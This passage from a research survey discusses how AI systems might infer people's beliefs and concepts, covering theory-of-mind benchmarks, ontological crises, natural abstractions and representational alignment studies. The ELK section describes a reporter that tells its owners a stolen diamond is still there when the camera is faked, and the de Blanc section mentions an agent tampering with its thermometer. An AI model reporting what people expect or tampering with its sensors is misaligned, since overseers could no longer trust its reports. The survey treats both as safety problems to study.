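| Jha and colleagues | A program that reproduces the behaviour | The situation and the available actions | No, although a program may show what someone responds to |
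| Zhang and colleagues | Goals and beliefs | How mental states lead to actions | No |

The first system comes closest to inferring a construal. If the description said that the gate might be locked, the system could infer that the commuter believes it is. But someone would have to think to mention the gate. Ying and colleagues had Gemini write only one model of the environment for each scene, because the descriptions left little doubt about the rules. If Gemini wrote several, some with the gate and some without, the planning program could treat each as a possible T̃ and infer T̃ together with the reward, as in the simulated mazes with notches. None of the three papers does this.

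### Stating a belief and planning with it

To infer a belief from someone's actions, an observer has to work out what a person with that belief would do. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested whether language models can do this for scheduling problems. In each story, five people share their calendars and have to schedule five meetings. Each calendar has 16 slots, which may be free, blocked, or taken by an appointment that can be moved with a penalty. Two people then learn that an appointment they could have moved has to stay where it is. In one version, everyone hears about this, and in the other, only one intermediary does.

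The language model reads the whole story, so it has more information than some of the people in it. It must state what each person believes about all 80 slots. In a separate question, it must give the cheapest schedule based on what each person knows, and a program checks the answer. A schedule can therefore be correct for someone even if it would fail in reality.

All six models gave complete answers to both questions for 91 stories, which include 455 individual perspectives. Claude Opus 5.5 stated all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but found the cheapest schedule in only 309 cases (67.9 per cent). The next table covers more answers, with 825 sets of beliefs and 485 schedules for each model. Its last column counts the 19 cases in which someone's limited knowledge made a schedule look cheaper than any that would work.

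| Model | Beliefs fully correct | Cheapest schedule found | Correct in the 19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 69% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 89% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 52% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 13% | 0 |

Claude's score of 309 is weak evidence about its ability to use a person's perspective, because in 96 per cent of the 485 scheduling cases the best schedule in reality was also the best one from the person's point of view. A model that ignored perspectives but scheduled perfectly would have scored 96 per cent, so most of Claude's failures must be failures to solve the scheduling problem. Giving Claude the correct beliefs in symbols helped only partly, raising its score from 232 to 283 in a subset of 335 cases. The 19 cases test the use of someone's perspective much more directly,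 and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got only about half of them right. Gemini got them all right, so not all current models have this weakness.

Claude, which had scored perfectly on beliefs, did worse on a second set of stories, in which people move objects around a house. When someone had no information about where an object was, Claude recognised this in only 561 of 1,159 cases, while Gemini did so every time. An assistant that made this error with the commuter would wrongly assume she knew about the gate, as standard IRL does. In both sets of stories, the model also read a full account of events, from which it could work out what each person had seen or heard. An assistant that sees only the commuter's walk has no such account.

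### What is typical and what this person's actions show

The main objection to using language models for this purpose is that they may report what people usually care about, regardless of what this person does. Peng and colleagues themselves write that language models have sensible priors over "typical" preferences. Their method is especially vulnerable to this problem. If a user steered the robot around the shirt because she had just washed it, and let it walk over the drill, GPT-4 would receive the same information as it would for a user who protects electronics: the two scenes, the instruction and the fact that the behaviour differed. It could not tell the two users apart. If it answered "avoid electronics", the robot would represent the drill but not the shirt, and so could not learn what she wanted.

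Later methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* says that its use of common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' household tests, a language model gives a low prior to odd goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. The prior is useful because without it the system could explain every action by a goal that includes every object in the house. Removing it lowered the speedup from 19.1 to 17.0 per cent. But someone with an odd goal will need to give the system more evidence before it infers that goal.

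*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) separates the prior from the evidence, so that the evidence can overrule a bad prior. A language model that also processes images proposes programs that describe what a demonstrator was trying to do, including the relevant objects, the order of steps and any constraints. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if that program were correct. For example, a detour suggests an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available.

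The planner also gives a higher score to an aim that explains what would otherwise be a coincidence. Suppose only 2 per cent of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. A demonstration that keeps the mug upright is then 50 times as likely if keeping it upright was part of the aim. If that aim had a 1 per cent probability beforehand, its probability rises to 34 per cent after one such demonstration and 96 per cent after two. With one demonstration, the method's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods in which the model planned without this scoring, and with three it was 28 points higher.

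The scoring has two limits. The planner can only score explanations that the language model proposes, though the model receives the scores and can revise its proposals over several rounds. The planner also uses the robot's reconstruction of the scene, so the scoring assumes the demonstrator saw what the robot sees. If someone took a detour because they overlooked a gap, the method would treat the detour as intentional.

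An experiment with the shirt and the drill could show whether a model uses a person's actions. Half of the users would have the usual preference and half the reverse. The model would guess each user's reason three times: without any paths, with the user's own paths, and with paths from someone in the other group. Its answer will change with the paths if it uses the actions, and stay the same if it relies only on what is typical. The groups should be equal in size, because if 95 per cent of users had the usual preference, a model that ignored the paths and always guessed that preference would be right 95 per cent of the time.

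The model should also change its estimate by the right amount. Suppose it gives the unusual reason a probability of 10 per cent before seeing the paths, and the paths are 20 times as likely if that reason is true as if it is false. It should then raise the probability to 69 per cent. A much lower figure would mean the model gives the person's actions too little weight.

The café example could extend this test to construals. All participants would earn more at café A, but some would not know about the gate and others would have to pay to use it. The payment would be set so that both groups choose alike. If a model is given only these choices, any confident answer that someone has overlooked the gate must come from its assumptions about people in general. Its answers for the two groups should differ only after all participants have been told that the gate is open and have chosen again.

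## Arguments and measurements on concepts that people and AI systems may not share

A language model can suggest "avoid electronics" as the reason for a detour only because it groups drills with laptops, as most people do. But an AI system may group things in a way that cuts across a person's categories, as with Li's two colour-blind men.

### Two categories that agree until a new case appears

On Saturdays the commuter wants a café where she can easily find a table. To her, a café is full when customers occupy more than half of its seats. Her assistant has seat and customer counts for every café, but it sorts the cafés by whether they are busy, which it defines as having more than 20 customers.

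| Café | Seats | Customers | Her category | The assistant's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge café | 40 | 10 | Has room | Quiet |
| Park café | 40 | 30 | Full | Busy |
| Market hall | 100 | 30 | Has room | Busy |
| Corner bar | 12 | 10 | Full | Quiet |

So far she has only chosen between the Bridge café and the Park café, and she picks the one with more room 95 per cent of the time. "She avoids full cafés" and "she avoids busy cafés" predict the same choices, so an observer who starts with equal priors will still assign each explanation a probability of 50 per cent after a thousand Saturdays.

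Then she has to choose between the market hall and the corner bar. If she avoids full cafés, she goes to the hall 95 per cent of the time, and if she avoids busy ones, 5 per cent. A single visit to the hall therefore favours "full" by 19 to 1, but only if the observer already considers "full" a possible explanation. An assistant that has only the concept "busy" must treat the visit as noise or make an exception for the hall. The exception fits her choice, but the assistant will still recommend the corner bar, where she would have to squeeze in.

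This case is easy to fix because the assistant could calculate "full" from numbers it already has. Three arguments from AI safety research are about cases where nobody knows the right calculation, or where there may not be one.

### Goals that refer to an outdated model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its own model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a model based on quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all.

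Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors register, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the room and not the thermometer, and the agent might learn to tamper with the thermometer.

His alternative is to translate the new model into the old one. The translation φ(o | s) gives the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state o in the old one, and the agent values the new state accordingly:

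U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

A computer looks for a translation in each direction between the two models, so that either model can predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. De Blanc tried this with an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The translation also matched the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and it split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third.

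The goal would have been harder to translate if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, those descriptions refer to different cells. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth, even if its programmers had meant the cell two steps from the left end.

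De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to be written out in full, but an observer of the commuter has only one of them.

### Values about things that only a person's model contains

*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, discusses the same difficulty for a person and an AI system that helps her. Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables, quantities that a model infers but does not observe. The commuter sees the barista smile, but she cares whether he is happy, and the smile could be forced. She also wants him to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with only believing that he is.

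The inputs to her reward are therefore variables in her own model, whereas IRL usually defines the reward over states in the observer's model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the observer's model, correspond to her variables. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An assistant that plans with her model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the assistant's own model contains no ghosts whose happiness it could increase.

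Watching a person for longer does not always help a system learn what she values. Her actions depend on her estimates of the latent variables, so they cannot show how she would value the cases in which those estimates are wrong. They also do not show how much she cares about people her choices never affect. Asking her can mislead the system too. If it shows her pictures of possible worlds to rank, she will give a low rank to those in which she notices a mass grave, and the system may wrongly conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

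Wentworth assumes an ideal reasoner, so the problem does not come from human carelessness. He accepts that many concepts correspond to something in the world. For example, trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could recognise that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Translating between a system's variables and a person's

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. Its owners want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

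Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the system's own variables into the person's, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened, so the training cases cannot separate them, as with "full" and "busy". If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

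Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for one part of this problem, finding how a system's variables correspond to a person's. This can be easy, as when a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the system records what is at each point in space. A short program could find the diamond by searching those points. Translation would be harder if the system reasoned about whole societies without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the system's variables as concepts.

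Preferring simple reporters may favor the direct translator in a small system, but could select the human simulator in a large enough one. The direct translator only has to define the person's concepts, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce her entire way of reasoning. But as the system grows, the direct translator may need to become more complicated, while the human simulator stays the same size.

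These are deliberately worst-case arguments, so a counterexample only has to be possible. They do not show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

The commuter's assistant would need something like both reporters, because it has to simulate her beliefs about the gate when predicting her walk and express what its own map contains in her terms when advising her. An assistant that mixes up the two will either expect her to use a gate she doesn't know is open or fail to tell her about it.

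### The natural abstraction hypothesis

How serious these problems are depends on how differently people and AI systems divide up the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they will do so in much the same way. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three claims. First, a short summary of most physical systems is enough to predict their effects on things far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle affects the rest of the machine. Second, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. Third, many kinds of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as mainly empirical and said the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

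Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable in someone's model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion of the gas give almost no further information about those in a distant portion, and any sizeable portion is enough to work out the temperature.

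Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has latent variables that satisfy mediation. If Alice's are also redundant, they are a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, because Bob's must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent variables. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each of them.

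The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch usually reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore also tell which side came up more often in the first batch, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. With only one flip in each batch, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.92 bits and the guarantee would be useless.

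The share of occupied seats in a café may be approximately redundant too, since either half of the room gives a similar figure. That would help the assistant find the scale the commuter uses, but the theorem does not determine where on the scale she starts to call a café full.

More seriously, someone with a simplified picture of a task may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The commuter and her assistant predict different outcomes when she pushes the gate. If she also sees people walk towards the gate and others arrive in the courtyard without connecting the two, her variables do not satisfy mediation. The guarantee covers people who model the relevant part of the world well, but people often don't, which is largely why construals are interesting.

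### Objections to natural abstractions

In the comments on Wentworth's 2021 post, one reader separates the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that each situation has a unique set of them. Competing schools of thought within one science seem to count against the stronger claim, which is the one that would make translation easy. Another reader expects "tree" to be more natural than "justice", because people's ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

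A third objection is that people's concepts depend on the job they have to do. When traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia sail between two islands, they imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. They mistook part of the navigators' representation for one of the navigators' goals, which is the same mistake as inferring that the commuter prefers the worse café.

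According to a reply in the same discussion, people's needs do affect which abstractions they use, since a tribe near the equator may have no use for the concept of snow. But on this view, natural abstractions are separate from one another, so two people will not have intuitive ideas of snow that are almost identical but slightly different. That would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. If the reply is right, an observer has to choose from a limited list of categories, which is much easier than searching through every possible grouping.

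In *The Plan*, his update for the end of 2025, Wentworth reports that natural latents help explain which information a model has to carry but explain much less about how a mind represents it. He and Lorell were by then mainly looking for the next step. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), the work relies on an unsatisfactory list of examples that is only loosely connected to the mathematics.

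### How researchers measure representational alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which two minds or systems judge the same things to be similar or different. Researchers can measure it without knowing what either side's categories are. They collect a similarity score for every pair of items from people, calculate another set from a model's internal representations, and check whether the two sets put the pairs in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

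ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In an invented example, four items form six pairs, and the most similar pair has rank 6.

| Pair | Person's rank | Model's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and oak | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Lizard and dog | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lizard and fern | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lizard and oak | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog and oak | 2 | 2 | 0 |
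| Dog and fern | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. Despite this apparently good agreement, the model places the lizard closer to a fern than to a dog. An odd-one-out question about the lizard, the dog and the fern would show the disagreement directly, because the person would pick the fern and the model would pick the dog.

### Where vision models diverge from people

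*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) used odd-one-out questions to compare vision models with 473 people. Some questions showed images from broadly different categories, some showed images from a single category, and others tested the boundary between categories. The researchers scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority of people; guessing would score 33 per cent.

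| Type of question | Original models | After training on human-like judgements | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at finding category boundaries but weak on broad relations, such as that between two animals that look nothing alike. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also handle language, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. Both Gemini models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

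To improve the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model to match people's odd-one-out answers, used it to label a much larger set of images, and then trained the other models on those labels. On the broad questions, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. The models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On broad questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from below 0.19 to about 0.5.

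The gains show that a model can learn people's broad groupings from their judgements. But the target was an average over many people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures.

### Where language models diverge from people

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the embeddings into groups, then compared those groups with the human categories. Their main score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups.

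The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55, so the models reproduced a good part of the human categories. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues compared people's ratings of how typical an item is, such as a robin or a penguin as a bird, with how close the item's embedding was to that of the category name. The correlation was below 0.15 for most text-generating models, though it reached 0.38 for BERT. These results concern embeddings, so a model might still answer sensibly if asked which bird is more typical. The study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it required access to the embeddings.

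They also argue that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. Their measure adds two terms:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

The first term is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. The second term is larger when the groups are more spread out. Groups formed from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories, but the algorithm that formed them is designed to produce groups with little spread in the embeddings, which lowers L. Human categories did not develop to be compact in a language model's embeddings, so their higher L is weak evidence about how efficiently people think.

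### Agreement between models

Wentworth and Lorell cite a different kind of evidence for shared concepts, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this by estimating how high the scores would be by chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Image and text models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

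Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence because of how it treats the choice of the best-matching layer. They regard the question as open. The choice of layer also affects comparisons with people. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the layer closest to human judgements varied markedly between networks. Shani and colleagues found that the layers that best separated categories were worse at capturing typicality.

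### From available concepts to the one a person is using

High alignment is useful evidence that a system can represent the distinctions people make. If Rane and colleagues are right that shared concepts must come before shared values, a system with poor alignment will be poor at learning what people want. For instance, a model that groups lizards with ferns would have difficulty inferring from a few examples that someone likes animals.

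But researchers usually collect similarity judgements without giving people a task, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context. People group the same items differently depending on what they are doing, as they did in Nosofsky's categorisation tasks. A system could know exactly how similar the commuter generally finds the cafés and still not know whether she is attending mainly to size or to noise today.

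Alignment can therefore supply candidates, such as "full" and "busy", and perhaps a prior for each, but it is her choice between the market hall and the corner bar that distinguishes them. Likewise, a system may represent how gates resemble doors and differ from walls exactly as she does, but this gives it no information about whether she has thought of the gate to the courtyard.

An experiment could measure a model's alignment with people separately from its ability to infer how a person groups things from their actions. Participants would first judge how similar a set of cafés are, with no purpose in mind. Half would then choose cafés for a meeting and half for reading alone, and a model would infer each person's grouping from a few choices. If two models had equal alignment scores but one inferred the groupings much better, the difference would have to come from how the models use people's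 actions.
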